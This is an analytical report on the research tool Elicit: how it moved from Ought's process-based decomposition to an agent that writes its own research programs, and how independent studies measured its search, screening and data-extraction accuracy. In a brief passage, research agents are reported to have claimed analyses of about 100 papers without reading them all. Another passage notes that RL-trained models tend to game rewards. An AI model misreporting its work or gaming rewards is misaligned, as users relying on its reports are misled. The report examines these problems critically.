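This defense works for questions about published papers, because a person can read the paper and write down the correct answer. It is less convincing for long-term forecasts and policy decisions, where developers would have to choose steps by whether they looked sound. Pruning, added context and the questions about trial arms all looked sound, and without the gold standard the developers would have had little reason to drop the first two.

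GPT-3 was partly at fault. Ought's definition of a good recipe assumes that someone does each step well, and GPT-3 often did not. Developers can also test steps one at a time. To test the question about blinding, they could give the model descriptions of several trials and have people judge its replies. Reppert and colleagues did something similar when they measured how many relevant paragraphs a program found. This kind of testing could work even when no one knows the final answer, as long as people can recognize a good answer to each step.

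They described further obstacles in their conclusion. Their programs were still fairly simple, even those that made hundreds of calls, and finding the cause of an error took too long. Complex programs also cost more than a single call. They expected that models would eventually write and repair the steps themselves, and that people would still be able in principle to understand how the answers came about.

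### When the whole paper fits

Reppert and colleagues wrote that their decompositions mostly helped the model make better use of long texts. The version of GPT-3 they used could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, or roughly 3,000 words, including its reply. According to *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the papers behind a set of nearly 1,000 QASPER questions average 4,672 tokens. The single-prompt method in the placebo test therefore had to leave out part of any paper that didn't fit, so its poor result is weak evidence of what a model can do with the whole text.

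Current models rarely face that limit with a single paper. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) describes a system that read 536 papers in full, each in a single request. *ElectroChemLLM* (2026) also uses one request per paper, because information about a battery fluid or similar substance may be spread across several sections.

A single prompt can now beat a series of steps. In *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of collecting data from 90 papers on intercropping, the practice of growing two crops together. The first used a single prompt, the second used one call to mark the relevant text and another to build the data table from it, and the third used a team of AI agents. The single prompt scored highest with all six models they tried, though none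 of the methods was close to fully accurate.

Some of that advantage arose because the agents often returned nothing. When Lu and colleagues counted only papers for which all three methods had produced data, the single prompt still did best with four of the six models. They examined eight papers by hand and found that the two-step method sometimes lost context when it reduced a paper to marked passages. Each row of data had to match a crop mixture with the same crops grown separately under similar conditions, and the necessary details might be spread across the text, a table and a footnote.

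By contrast, a test on medical trials suggested that selecting the relevant text before answering improved accuracy. *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM* (Jiang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) checked whether trial reports contained the details that official guidelines recommend, such as where the researchers obtained ethics approval. A small model trained for this picked out relevant sentences, and GPT-5 answered from those. This scored 0.822 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.893 when experts picked the sentences. In a side test, GPT-5 scored 0.476 when given the full text and 0.591 when it found the relevant text itself before answering.

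The side test covered only ten questions and five pairs of articles, so it cannot support a firm conclusion. It may also have put the full-text method at a disadvantage. The people who prepared the correct answers mostly worked from sentences that experts had already selected. If the experts had selected none for a question, the dataset could automatically record the detail as missing. A model that correctly found the detail elsewhere in the paper would then lose points.

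Even so, the two studies are compatible. Many of the questions about trial reports concern a single detail, so a few sentences are enough to answer them. Getting the crop data required connecting distant parts of a paper. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) describes the same pattern for long texts in general. Splitting can help when the text is very long, and can even let smaller models beat more advanced ones, but it fails when the answer depends heavily on links between the pieces.

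Accuracy also depends on how finely a task is split. *Harnessing Large‐Language Models for Efficient Data Extraction in Systematic Reviews* describes an attempt to extract data from lung cancer trials using a separate prompt for each item. These prompts gave the model too little context and did not work across trials with different numbers of arms. Larger prompts, each covering a group of related items, produced much better results.

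In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a program loses when later steps don't receive the original question. They used math problems and small to medium-sized models. In the worst case, a model solved 15% of the problems when each step received only the previous step's output, 55.5% when every step also received the problem, and 79.5% when it answered in a single call. The loss depended heavily on what each step passed on. When one step listed the quantities in a problem, telling the model to include the relationships between them reduced the loss for all nine models tested on one set of problems.

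Models still have trouble with long prompts. *Periscope* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models paid less attention to the middle of a long text, and became less accurate as the text grew even when they had found the right passage. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses QASPER again to test models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, giving them either 11 papers at once or paragraphs selected by a search. Their main difficulty was finding the evidence. Failure to find it had also caused every missed report of adherence in Ought's baseline.

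Finding passages first also helps readers see what an answer is based on. Reppert and colleagues objected to the single prompt partly because they could not tell which part of the paper an answer came from. Jiang and colleagues thought a verdict was of little use to an author or editor without the right supporting sentence. A program can now select that evidence and still give the model the whole paper for the answering step, which GPT-3's short input limit often prevented in 2022.

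## How has Elicit changed since it became a company?

In January 2023, when Reppert and colleagues published their tests, Elicit belonged to the nonprofit Ought, whose staff had designed every step Elicit took. By the end of that year, Elicit was a company with outside investors, and by the end of 2025, a language model was choosing many of the steps.

### Leaving Ought

On September 25, 2023, Ought announced that it had sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation. Most of Ought's staff moved there. Three directors with no conflict of interest (Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt) decided to sell. They took advice from nonprofit lawyers and used an independent valuation.

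The directors gave two reasons for the sale: Elicit could raise money and grow faster as a company, and the shares Ought now held in it made the sale a prudent financial decision in itself. They did not announce the price or the size of the stake. They wrote that Ought might resume its activities if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors.

Elicit raised $9 million at the same time. The venture fund Fifty Years led the round, and individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Thomas Ebeling, a former head of the drug company Novartis. Elicit reported over 200,000 users a month, about twenty times as many as in August 2022. In February 2025, Spark Capital and Footwork led a $22 million round. Elicit then reported more than 400,000 users a month and planned to expand beyond academic research.

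In 2022, Stuhlmüller had expected that a for-profit company would find it harder to put alignment ahead of what users wanted. In April 2024, the founders told Latent Space that the change had been uneventful because Ought was already releasing features every week. They also thought their mission and profits were closely linked, since Elicit would make no money if it didn't help people discover the truth. But this link holds only if customers notice when the tool fails, and Ought began by working on the problem that people often can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

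### Safety by example

In October 2023, Elicit described two ways it hoped to make AI safer. The first was to help people reason well about important decisions, including AI policy. The second was to build a successful product out of "bounded components", with direct supervision of the reasoning steps, and so persuade others to do the same. Elicit hoped that users would learn they could demand transparency and control, that companies would learn how to provide them, and that the laboratories training the largest models would support those companies. A few months later, Elicit used the term "alignment windfalls" for safety methods that also create immediate value for a business.

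The laboratories do not seem to have followed Elicit's example. In June 2026, Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution that he thought they scored models' final outputs in detail but did little to evaluate how the models produced them. He was speculating, since laboratories publish little about this. He also thought they were moving slightly in Elicit's direction, and mentioned a recent Anthropic feature for running workflows. He did not suggest that Elicit had caused this shift, and laboratories have their own reasons to want models that follow instructions.

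### Who chooses the steps?

Elicit released a series of products in which different people, and eventually a model, chose the steps. Most of the dates below come from Elicit's log of updates (Elicit, 2026).

| Introduced | Product | Who chooses the steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Tables of papers and extracted data | Elicit's staff, though users can add columns |
| March 2024 | Notebooks | The user, one step at a time |
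| January 2025 | Systematic Review | Elicit's staff set the order, and the user sets the criteria |
| February 2025 | Reports | Elicit's staff |
| December 2025 | Research agent (beta) | A model, after asking the user some questions |
| March 2026 | Interface for other software | Whoever wrote that software, using Elicit's workflows as parts |
| August 2026 | Elicit Research Agent | A model |
| August 2026 | Skills | The user, who writes a procedure for the agent |
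| September 2026 | Routines | The agent proposes instructions, and the user edits and approves them |

The tables became more flexible before anything replaced them. In 2021 Elicit answered a question separately for each paper, and the researcher had to combine the answers. The version released with the 2023 funding could list all the effects of creatine it found across many papers. By April 2024 users could choose from more than 30 ready-made columns, read the instructions behind each one, and copy and change them. Someone interested only in animal studies, for instance, could change the column on study populations to report only on rats. Elicit's staff still designed the workflow, but users could rewrite some of the instructions.

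Notebooks went further by letting a researcher add searches, summaries and other steps to a single page in any order. The founders told Latent Space that the human was the agent in this first version, and that a model would next predict which step the user was about to take. Once the model could do so with 99.9% accuracy, they saw little reason for Elicit to wait for the user instead of carrying out the step itself.

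The founders also said that longer prompts were changing their approach to decomposition. When a model could read only part of a paper, Elicit had to find the right passage before asking for an answer. Once the whole paper fit in the prompt, the model could answer first, and Elicit then had to find the passage that supported the answer. They described this as a shift from breaking down tasks to breaking down the evaluation of those tasks. Ought had made a similar switch in March 2019, from producing answers to judging them.

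The two workflows of early 2025 gave the user less freedom than notebooks, and both follow the steps of a systematic review. As the founders described it, about five people may work on a review for over a year, narrowing perhaps 10,000 papers down to between 50 and a few hundred. Two people usually extract the same details from each paper, and a third reviews their work. Elicit's Systematic Review workflow takes a researcher through the search, screening, extraction and write-up, and lets them set the criteria along the way. The Reports workflow automates a similar process, so the user only has to supply a question.

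Elicit's API, which lets other software use Elicit, began as a preview in March 2026 and opened fully in July. Programmers can use it to request a search, a report or an entire systematic review, and can set the criteria for each part of the review. AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT can also use Elicit. An assistant planning a drug study might query Elicit about a side effect and use the answer in a larger plan. Elicit would answer without access to that plan, much like a participant in Mosaic, who answered a subquestion without knowing the question it came from.

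### Writing a program for each question

Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that Elicit began rebuilding its product around agents in March or April 2025. The difficulty was using the newest models' flexibility without losing control over what they did.

Stuhlmüller gave an example from an informal test in June 2026. His team asked several research agents, including Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit, to analyze about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. The team then asked the agents how many papers they had actually analyzed. He said the typical reply was that the model had not read all 100. The report alone would not have revealed this. He blamed training that rewards models for producing good-looking results, regardless of how they got them. He gave no scores for the systems, so the example doesn't show how common the problem is.

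Elicit solved this by designing a small programming language. Its basic commands are pieces of research work, such as screening a paper or extracting data from it. The agent writes a program out of these commands, and ordinary software runs it. If the program calls for a model to screen 100 papers, the software makes a separate request for each one, so the agent can't stop early or skip papers. Byun said that with 10,000 documents, Elicit can guarantee that number 9,999 goes through the same process as number 5.

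Elicit (2025) released the first version of its agent to paying users on December 9, 2025. It offered four kinds of task: comparing competing products, mapping a field of research, analyzing clinical trials, and exploring any other topic. Before starting, the agent asks which sources to favor, what form the results should take, and what the question should cover.

Elicit's staff still decide what the basic commands do, while the model decides which commands to use, in what order and with what criteria. This division is sensible, but Byun's guarantee covers only whether the program runs as written. If someone asks about treatments for a rare disease and the agent writes a program that excludes every trial with fewer than 1,000 participants, the software will apply that rule perfectly and may discard all the useful evidence. A model can also misread a paper at any step, even if the software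 gives it every paper.

### What Ought had asked for

In 2022 Ought defined process-based systems as ones built on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps". Elicit's agent fits the first part fairly well, because screening and extraction have clear roles and people can test each separately. A program made from them is also much easier to read than the activity inside a neural network.

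Supervision is harder when the steps are new each time. With a fixed workflow, Elicit's staff could study the steps before anyone used them, test them on papers with known answers, and fix any step that failed, which improved the workflow for every user. An agent may write a new program for a question to which nobody has prepared an answer. Elicit can test how good its agent's programs are on average, but only the user is there to check the one written for their question, and they may have come to Elicit because they didn't know how to do the research.

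Ought's April 2022 roadmap offered a partial remedy in its example about caffeine and longevity, where Elicit would propose a procedure that the researcher could change before accepting the results. In the 2025 beta, users answered questions beforehand, watched the agent work and could ask for changes afterwards. Elicit did not mention a step where users approved the program itself.

Later products gave users more control. In *AI-powered research is now multiplayer*, Mohanty and Annamalai (2026), who work at Elicit, introduced Skills, which let researchers write down a procedure and share it with colleagues. A team could record which sources to check and how to judge them, and have the agent follow the same method every time. Elicit also supplies some ready-made Skills. With Skills, people who know the subject can again do part of the decomposition themselves.

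Routines let the agent repeat a job every day or week. *Introducing Routines* (Annamalai, 2026) gives the example of a weekly search for new evidence on CAR-T therapies, which use a patient's modified immune cells against cancer. The agent updates a summary with findings that change the current understanding and reports what it changed. The user can edit the instructions before switching the Routine on, which is close to what Ought had planned in 2022. Once the Routine is on, the agent decides each week which findings meet that standard. A user who reads only the weekly update may notice a mistaken addition, but has little reason to look for an important paper that the agent dismissed.

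At the same time, Elicit turned its older tools for finding papers and extracting data into skills for the agent. People can still open their old sessions but must continue the work with the agent. The table, Elicit's main product since 2021, became one of several outputs the agent can select.

Elicit's earlier position allowed for this change. In October 2023, Elicit wrote that good reasoning should follow a deliberate plan, made in advance or "on the fly". It also required that any reasoning shown to users reflect what actually caused the answer. A program that software executes meets this requirement better than an explanation a model writes afterwards, though it does not show why the model chose that program.

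### Models from other companies

Elicit's users cannot choose the model. Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution that customers pay Elicit to work out which model is best at each job. A powerful model typically directs the work and hands simpler tasks to smaller, cheaper ones. Elicit added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and reported the next month that Opus was better than three rivals at extracting data and writing reports with fewer hallucinations. Stuhlmüller later recalled that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had done better than Opus on one measure, the share of claims that the evidence directly supported. Elicit was using Gemini for some tasks in April 2026, but by June Stuhlmüller wasn't sure whether it still was.

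Elicit still fine-tunes some models, mainly to do large jobs efficiently. It does not train its own general model or further train existing ones to reason about hard-to-check questions. This is a large change from 2021, when fine-tuning was Ought's main way of improving one-sentence answers.

It also means that Elicit depends on a kind of training it has strongly criticized. Elicit's *Against RL*, from January 2025, describes reinforcement learning as at best an intermediate step towards safe superintelligent systems and at worst "an incredibly unsafe dead end". It objects that models trained this way learn little from each example, reason in ways people cannot follow, and tend to game their rewards. It proposes instead a system that deliberately considers what to conclude from each piece of evidence, as a product manager does when working out why a new feature failed. Such learning could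 happen outside the language model, for example in written knowledge that people can inspect. Elicit was still researching this in 2026. Meanwhile, it builds inspectable programs around models that other companies have trained largely on outcomes.

Elicit's *BioDecisionBench*, a set of 40 tasks about drug development decisions, gives the clearest description of how the current agent reasons. One model writes an answer, a second criticizes it, and the first revises it. The second model has guidance on common errors, such as assuming that an association shows cause and effect. For example, cancer patients treated earlier in the day seemed to live longer in some studies. But in one trial, patients who lived near the hospital tended to get earlier appointments, and living nearby also makes it easier to get care in general. In preliminary tests without the criticism and revision, Elicit did no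 better than the other systems.

This result suggests that the agent's advantage on these tasks came from checking answers after a model wrote them, rather than from planning the work in steps. Elicit had thus adopted one of the remedies for hallucination that Stuhlmüller suggested in April 2022.

Elicit says the test measures the research process as well as the answer. However, the judges, which are also language models, score the written answer against a list of points it should make. An agent could earn credit for mentioning a weakness in a study even if it ignored that weakness when reaching its conclusion.

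Elicit's accounts of the training also conflict. In its update log, Elicit wrote that models "are trained on BioDecisionBench", but in the longer account it mentioned only guidance, criticism and revision. If the models were trained on the 40 tasks, comparisons with other companies' systems would be unfair. It seems more likely that the log is loosely worded, since Stuhlmüller had said two months earlier that Elicit was not doing this kind of training. In its August 2026 launch post, Elicit called the software around the models proprietary. It did not name the models that run the agent or publish the instructions they receive.

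### Does Elicit still believe in process supervision?

Elicit still uses much of Ought's vocabulary, at least with investors. *What's going on in AI?* (2026), part of an April investor update, lists task decomposition, "factored verification" and process supervision among Elicit's techniques. It describes the agent's programs as a more general form of the systematic review that makes it easier to check how a model reached its answer. The August launch post, written for customers, used the phrase "process verification". Checking a process is a weaker commitment than supervising it in Ought's original sense, which included training each part to do its own job well.

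Stuhlmüller had become less certain. He joked in June 2026 that he and his colleagues had been "young and naive" when they decided it was better for answers to be correct for the right reasons. He thought the justification had largely held up, but considered it an open question how much of the solution was checking the process and how much was checking the output.

His best argument for the process is that some answers can't be checked by themselves. Someone who asks for a program that passes certain tests can run the tests. If they ask whether any paper refutes a claim, a single paper can prove a "yes", but the only evidence for a "no" is that the search would have found such a paper if it existed. Elicit's *Planning is unsolved* similarly argues that people should judge business plans partly by whether the planner considered the relevant evidence and arguments. In an internal prototype,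 one model simulates how a drug trial might unfold, with slow enrollment or patients dropping out, and another looks for weaknesses in the plan.

### From open questions to drug companies

In 2019, Ought wanted machine learning to help with questions that have no quick measure of success. In 2020, it said its mission was to "automate and scale open-ended reasoning". In September 2023, Elicit said it shared Ought's mission, which it described as scaling up good reasoning with machine learning. A week later, it defined good reasoning as reasoning that reliably leads to true beliefs and good decisions. By August 2026, Elicit's mission was to scale up good reasoning "for high-stakes decisions".

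The underlying problem has hardly changed. Elicit now talks about turning hard-to-verify tasks into easy-to-verify ones. Ought's judges did roughly the same when they reduced a dispute about a long text to a choice between two quotations.

Elicit's users have changed much more. Ought had planned for Elicit to expand from literature reviews to other research, then organizational planning and individuals' decisions. By April 2026, Elicit had agreements with about 30% of the 20 largest drug companies and thought health economics suited it best. Health economists at these companies use clinical trials, patient records, economic models and indirect comparisons with other treatments to estimate whether a drug is worth its cost. Their estimates are hard to check, but companies will pay for help with them. Elicit told its investors that hard-to-verify work is usually difficult to sell because organizations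 like to buy things with measurable benefits.

Elicit admitted that health economics was not central to managing the effects of advanced AI, and wanted to expand quickly into policy and government. It expected to have little time, since it put the median forecast at around 2030 for AI to match human researchers at the leading laboratories.

It also acknowledged that much of health economics is about persuasion, because a company has to convince the authorities that its drug is worthwhile. An official reading the company's case is in a similar position to the judges in Ought's experiments, who had to rely on experts with an interest in the outcome. A tool that serves only the company could make a weak case more convincing. Elicit suggested helping regulators too, so that each side would push the other towards higher standards of reasoning.

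## Can users check Elicit's work, and how often is it right?

If Elicit reports that creatine improves memory, a user might want to see where that claim came from, why Elicit included some trials and left out others, and what steps led to the conclusion. In 2026, Elicit shows a lot about its sources, a fair amount about its exclusions, and less about the steps.

### What Elicit lets users see

The Elicit Research Agent adds citations to individual sentences, and the Systematic Review workflow links each extracted value to the passage, table or figure it came from. Users can check a claim quickly with these links, but the links do not show how Elicit reached it. For example, a sentence about creatine may cite a trial that found better memory, while the report omits five trials that found no effect. The conclusion could then be wrong even though every citation is accurate. A short quotation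 can also mislead, as when Ought's judges saw a few lines of a film review that meant something else in context.

Since April 2026, Elicit has also shown users why it excluded a paper, along with supporting quotes. Its workflow now supports PRISMA 2020, a standard for reporting systematic reviews. The standard requires reviewers to document their searches and exclusions, and to include a diagram of how they narrowed down the papers. Elicit records the searches and produces the diagram. This makes it easier to see what happened in a review, but a review can meet the standard and still exclude the wrong papers.

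When the search doesn't return a paper, users have no explanation to inspect. Elicit's semantic search, which matches meaning instead of exact words, ranks millions of papers, and users can't see why one ranked too low to be returned. Elicit acknowledges that this kind of search is less transparent and reproducible than a keyword search. It now offers both, so users can at least repeat a keyword search and get the same papers.

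The agent records the steps behind a conclusion in what Elicit calls a "methods trail". Users can see from such a record what the agent did, but not why the model chose to do it, and the model's own explanation may not be the real reason. Users also can't keep the models constant, because Elicit picks them. The 2026 review *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes* lists mostly GPT-4 and Claude models as running Elicit in September and October 2025. If the reviewers repeated their work a year later, they might be using a different system under the same name.

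### Elicit's test on Cochrane reviews

In May 2026 Elicit announced the results of a test on 994 Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence with a reputation for high quality. It scored itself at 95% for searching, 97% for screening abstracts, 99% for screening full texts and 96% for extracting data. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, describes the test's design. Four of the team work at Pfizer and four at Elicit. The team treated the Cochrane reviewers' published decisions as correct and tested each stage on a different set of reviews.

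| Stage | Sample | Result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 7,532 studies from 888 reviews | 95.0% | Share of a review's studies that Elicit's search returned, averaged over reviews |
| Abstract screening | 6,093 papers from 108 reviews | 96.9% | Share of suitable papers that Elicit kept |
| Full-text screening | 377 papers from 74 reviews | 99.5% | Share of suitable papers that Elicit kept |
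| Extraction | 319 tasks from 28 reviews | 95.6% | Share of answers that agreed with the review's own tables |

The screening figures don't measure how well Elicit rejects unsuitable papers. For full texts, the published rates imply that Elicit wrongly rejected about one of 213 suitable papers and wrongly accepted about 49 of 164 unsuitable ones. Overall, it judged 86.7% of the papers correctly, well below the 99% in the announcement. This is still a sensible balance for a systematic review, because a person can discard an unsuitable paper later but may never see a suitable one that Elicit has rejected.

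When screening abstracts, Elicit kept 7.5% of the unsuitable papers. This error rate matters more in a real search, where suitable papers are usually much rarer than the 15% in this test. If 50 of 5,000 papers were suitable, the same rates would mean Elicit kept about 48 of them along with 371 unsuitable ones. Someone would then read about 420 papers instead of 5,000, but would miss about two suitable ones.

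If errors at the three stages are independent, about 92% of suitable studies get through all three (0.950 × 0.969 × 0.995). Tang and colleagues did not measure this combined rate directly, because they tested the screening stages on papers from other sources instead of the results of Elicit's own search.

### What 60% recall means

Elicit scored much lower on BioASQ, a standard test of biomedical search. Experts write questions from their own work and list papers sufficient to answer each one. For the question of whether astronauts have a higher risk of cancer, they list two papers. If a system returns only one of them in its first 50 results, its recall for that question is 50%. Prasad (2026), in *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs*, averaged this figure over 5,486 questions. Elicit scored 60.3%, and the next-best system, a web search service called Exa, scored 40.3%.

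Prasad, who works at Elicit and also took part in the Cochrane test, could score only one of the four web services, Exa, at that depth because the other three returned too few papers. At ten results the gap was small. Elicit reached 39.1% and Perplexity 35.7%. Academic search engines are also tougher competition than web search. In an earlier test on the same questions, Elicit again reached 60.3%, while a keyword search of OpenAlex, a free catalog of research, reached 47.4%. Claude wrote the keyword queries, and a skilled librarian might have written better ones.

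BioASQ's experts listed enough papers to answer each question, not every relevant paper, so a search can return good papers that earn no credit. A score of 60% therefore does not mean that Elicit missed 40% of the useful evidence. Elicit found 57 groups of BioASQ questions with the same wording, and in 51 of them the lists of sufficient papers differed. BioASQ is therefore better for comparing search engines than for estimating how much a user will miss. Recall is easier to interpret when measured against a Cochrane review, which is supposed to include every suitable study.

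### Independent tests of searching

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, got far worse results from the tool than Elicit itself did. In February and March 2025, they used Elicit Pro's Systematic Review workflow to repeat four recent reviews, two of them from Cochrane. For each question, Elicit returned the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant and then screened them, using criteria the researchers had adjusted to match the original review. The table counts every suitable study that either the original reviewers or Elicit found.

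| Review | Suitable studies | Elicit never found | Elicit found but rejected | Elicit accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 58 | 31 | 11 | 16 |
| Cost-effectiveness of physical activity programs | 51 | 27 | 11 | 13 |
| Drugs in fertility treatment (Cochrane) | 52 | 12 | 4 | 36 |
| Breast reconstruction (Cochrane) | 45 | 21 | 8 | 16 |

On average, Elicit kept 39.5% of the suitable studies, compared with 94.5% for the original reviews. Most of the losses came from the search, which returned 115 of the 206 studies (56%). Screening then kept 70% of those. Most of the studies the search missed were in Semantic Scholar, the database Elicit was searching, so the main problem was ranking rather than coverage.

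The original reviews' 94.5% is inflated because the count excludes studies that both methods missed. Elicit found 11 suitable studies that the original reviewers had missed, several in journals outside the main medical databases. Lau and Golder therefore recommended using Elicit in addition to ordinary searching.

They were also impressed that 41.8% of the papers Elicit accepted were suitable, compared with 7.55% of the papers in the original searches. But this compares Elicit's results after screening with the original results before screening. Of the 2,000 papers Elicit returned before screening, 115 were suitable, or under 6%, so by that measure its searches were no more precise than the originals.

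Several differences may explain the gap between 56% and Elicit's later figure of 95%. Elicit has changed since early 2025, and it released new screening models in 2026. Its search was probably improving before 2025 too. Bernard, Sagawa and colleagues tested Elicit in April 2023 for *Using artificial intelligence for systematic review* (2025). Lau and Golder report that it found only 3 of the 17 studies in an existing review, or about 18%. Their own results, calculated the same way, ranged from 24% to 67%. But the two tests covered different topics, so the rise is only rough evidence of improvement.

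Recall also depends on the number of results. Lau and Golder could see only 500 papers per question, and Tang and colleagues' abstract does not give a limit for their searches. On BioASQ, Elicit's recall rose from 39% in the first ten results to 71% in the first 200. Elicit's workflow can now gather up to 40,000 papers, so a user can get higher recall by screening a longer list.

Elicit's test also counted only studies with a DOI, a permanent identifier that obscure reports often lack. The choice of topics probably helped too, since Cochrane reviews tend to ask precise medical questions, while two of Lau and Golder's reviews were about public health. But topic can't fully explain the difference, because Elicit's search found only 77% and 53% of the studies in Lau and Golder's two Cochrane reviews. Lau and Golder also chose recent reviews so that the model could not have learned from them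 which studies to include, a precaution that Tang and colleagues don't mention taking.

Elicit's screening was sometimes inconsistent in ways that users could notice. In the review of physical activity programs, it accepted nine studies from before 2015, although the criteria ruled them out. It also treated two copies of one paper as different studies, gave them scores of 4.1 and 4.8, and accepted only the second. In another review, it rejected one study with a score of 4.8 while accepting others with the same score. A user who checked only the accepted studies would have caught the wrong dates but not the rejected study.

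### How accurate is the extracted data?

Independent estimates of Elicit's accuracy at extracting data vary partly because researchers define errors differently. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, compared Elicit's answers about 20 medical trials with summaries that trained reviewers had written for a nursing database. They used the version available in August and September 2024. They found that 4.3% of Elicit's answers were wrong or clearly different, and another 45.7% left out something important. Elicit's accuracy was therefore about 96% if incomplete answers count as correct and 50% if they don't.

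Elicit did best on simple facts. It described the design of all 20 trials in more detail than the human summaries did, but left out important information about treatment effects in 19. Tang and colleagues asked about methods, participants and treatments, so their 95.6% figure does not cover the trials' results, which readers usually most want to know.

Citations help least when Elicit omits an important finding. If Elicit reports that a drug lowered blood pressure and links to the right sentence, the user can confirm that statement but won't learn from the link that the next paragraph reports no difference in heart attacks. To notice that, the user has to read the paper, or at least know what else to look for.

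Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, were more lenient about omissions and counted an answer as correct if it lacked only one piece of data. In July 2024 they gave Elicit and ChatGPT the same three tasks on 30 articles. Elicit scored 92% overall, with 100% on study design and participants but 77% on the outcome that each review was about. Four of its 90 answers contained made-up or mislabeled figures. ChatGPT scored 89%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study therefore found no clear advantage for the specialized tool over the chatbot, although 90 answers are too few to rule out a moderate one.

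Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues, in *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, looked beyond medicine to papers from seven reviews in the life and environmental sciences. They wrote instructions for 90 items, such as the species in a study, and revised each up to five times to get Elicit to answer correctly for at least seven of eight papers. They succeeded with 70 items, but only 48 of those met the same standard on eight new papers per review. A user who checks the first few rows of a table therefore can't assume that the rest are equally accurate.

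For 26 of the items, two people had also extracted the data independently. They disagreed with each other on 1.9% of the answers, while Elicit differed from their agreed answers on 10.6%. Elicit made some mistakes that a person would rarely make, such as taking a mention of ethics approval as proof that the researchers had registered their plan in advance. Elicit also exposed eight errors in the human data, less than 1% of the total.

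More recent evidence from Elicit is better. The company cites a randomized trial, covering 5,100 data points, in which 1.0% of the data Elicit extracted was hallucinated, about the same rate as for experienced human reviewers. Elicit can also now read charts and other figures, which the version that Bianchi and colleagues tested could not. But a low hallucination rate, like a working citation, is little help in judging what an answer leaves out.

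### Does Elicit give the same answer twice?

Lagisz and colleagues repeated their test from other users' accounts with the same papers and instructions. Elicit made its "high accuracy" mode the default for everyone in May 2025, before they had analyzed the results, so they ran the test again in June.

| Run | Accuracy | Same value as first run (of 536) | Same quotations | Same reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
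| First run | 86.6% | – | – | – |
| Different account | 85.6% | 476 | 200 | 158 |
| After the May 2025 change | 82.1% | 412 | 51 | 0 |

The values were fairly stable between accounts, but the quotations matched in only 37% of cases. (Lagisz and colleagues' abstract gives 46%, but by their own counts that is the share that did not match.) A different quotation may be just as good, because a paper may give its sample size in several places, and differently worded reasoning may give the same reason. Still, two colleagues who check the same value may see different evidence for it, so they should save what they saw.

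The change in May is more troubling because high accuracy mode turned 60 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only 26. The fall in overall accuracy could just about be due to chance, but anyone who had tuned their instructions to the old version would have had to test them again. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* warns that researchers may have to re-evaluate commercial AI tools even during a single project.

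Human reviewers are not perfectly repeatable either. Hamilton, Mckenzie and colleagues note in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* that several studies have challenged the common belief that anyone can repeat a systematic review and get the same result. But a librarian can publish the exact search terms, and another librarian can run them and look for mistakes. Lau and Golder thought Elicit's hidden search alone disqualified it as the main search method for a systematic review. Elicit now offers keyword searches, which largely answer this objection as long as people use them.

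### Do people check?

Researchers who use Elicit for published reviews say they check its work. For *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*, a 2026 review, one of three reviewers looked over every extraction. For *Digital Health Interventions to Prevent Posttraumatic Arthritis After Traumatic Knee Injury*, one author did the checking alone. The reviewers in *A Systematic Review on the Effects of Psychosocial Interventions* also checked everything. They found it easy to compare Elicit's output with the articles, but had to add statistics it had missed in tables.

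Checking is worthwhile even when mistakes are rare. In the review of ketogenic diets, Elicit and the human reviewers differed on only about 0.9% of the data fields, but the differences affected three of the 15 studies. With so few studies, one wrong number could change the overall result.

These researchers are probably among Elicit's most careful users, since journals expect them to describe their methods. A manager who receives a finished report doesn't have to do this. Lau and Golder cite a 2023 survey of 323 graduate nursing students in which 26% preferred Elicit to two standard medical databases, often because it was easy to use. This finding helps explain why people choose Elicit, but it doesn't show whether they open the citations.

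None of these studies measured whether seeing Elicit's quotes and exclusion reasons made people less likely to trust a wrong answer, or how much time they spent checking. In the accuracy tests, researchers found mistakes by comparing every answer with a known one, which ordinary users can't do, so the tests don't show how often users would find those mistakes.

Elicit argues that looking up each value by hand uses up much of the time AI saves, and that direct links solve this problem. One customer, the review specialist Farhad Shokraneh, described checking every data point from over 100 studies and finishing a review in a day. In an eight-hour day, that is less than five minutes per study, which is enough to confirm a few linked facts but not to read the papers for anything Elicit left out.

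Checking is also discouraging when errors are rare. At a hallucination rate of 1%, a user has to open about 100 links to find one invented value. Spot checks of rejected papers find even fewer mistakes. In the Cochrane test, about 29 of the 4,800 abstracts that Elicit rejected were suitable. A user who reread 100 randomly chosen rejected abstracts would have a 55% chance of finding no mistakes, and might wrongly conclude that Elicit had made none.

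Lagisz and colleagues and Helms Andersen and colleagues both recommend instead that a person and Elicit extract the data separately and that another person settle any disagreements. The first person can't be swayed by Elicit's answer, and nobody has to guess which answers look suspicious. Helms Andersen and colleagues' results suggest that comparing separate answers could work well even with two AI tools. Elicit made mistakes in ten answers and ChatGPT in 14, but they made the same mistake only once, so a comparison could have exposed all the others. When a person does one of the extractions, though, someone still has to read every paper, so Elicit replaces only one of the two people who would normally extract the data.
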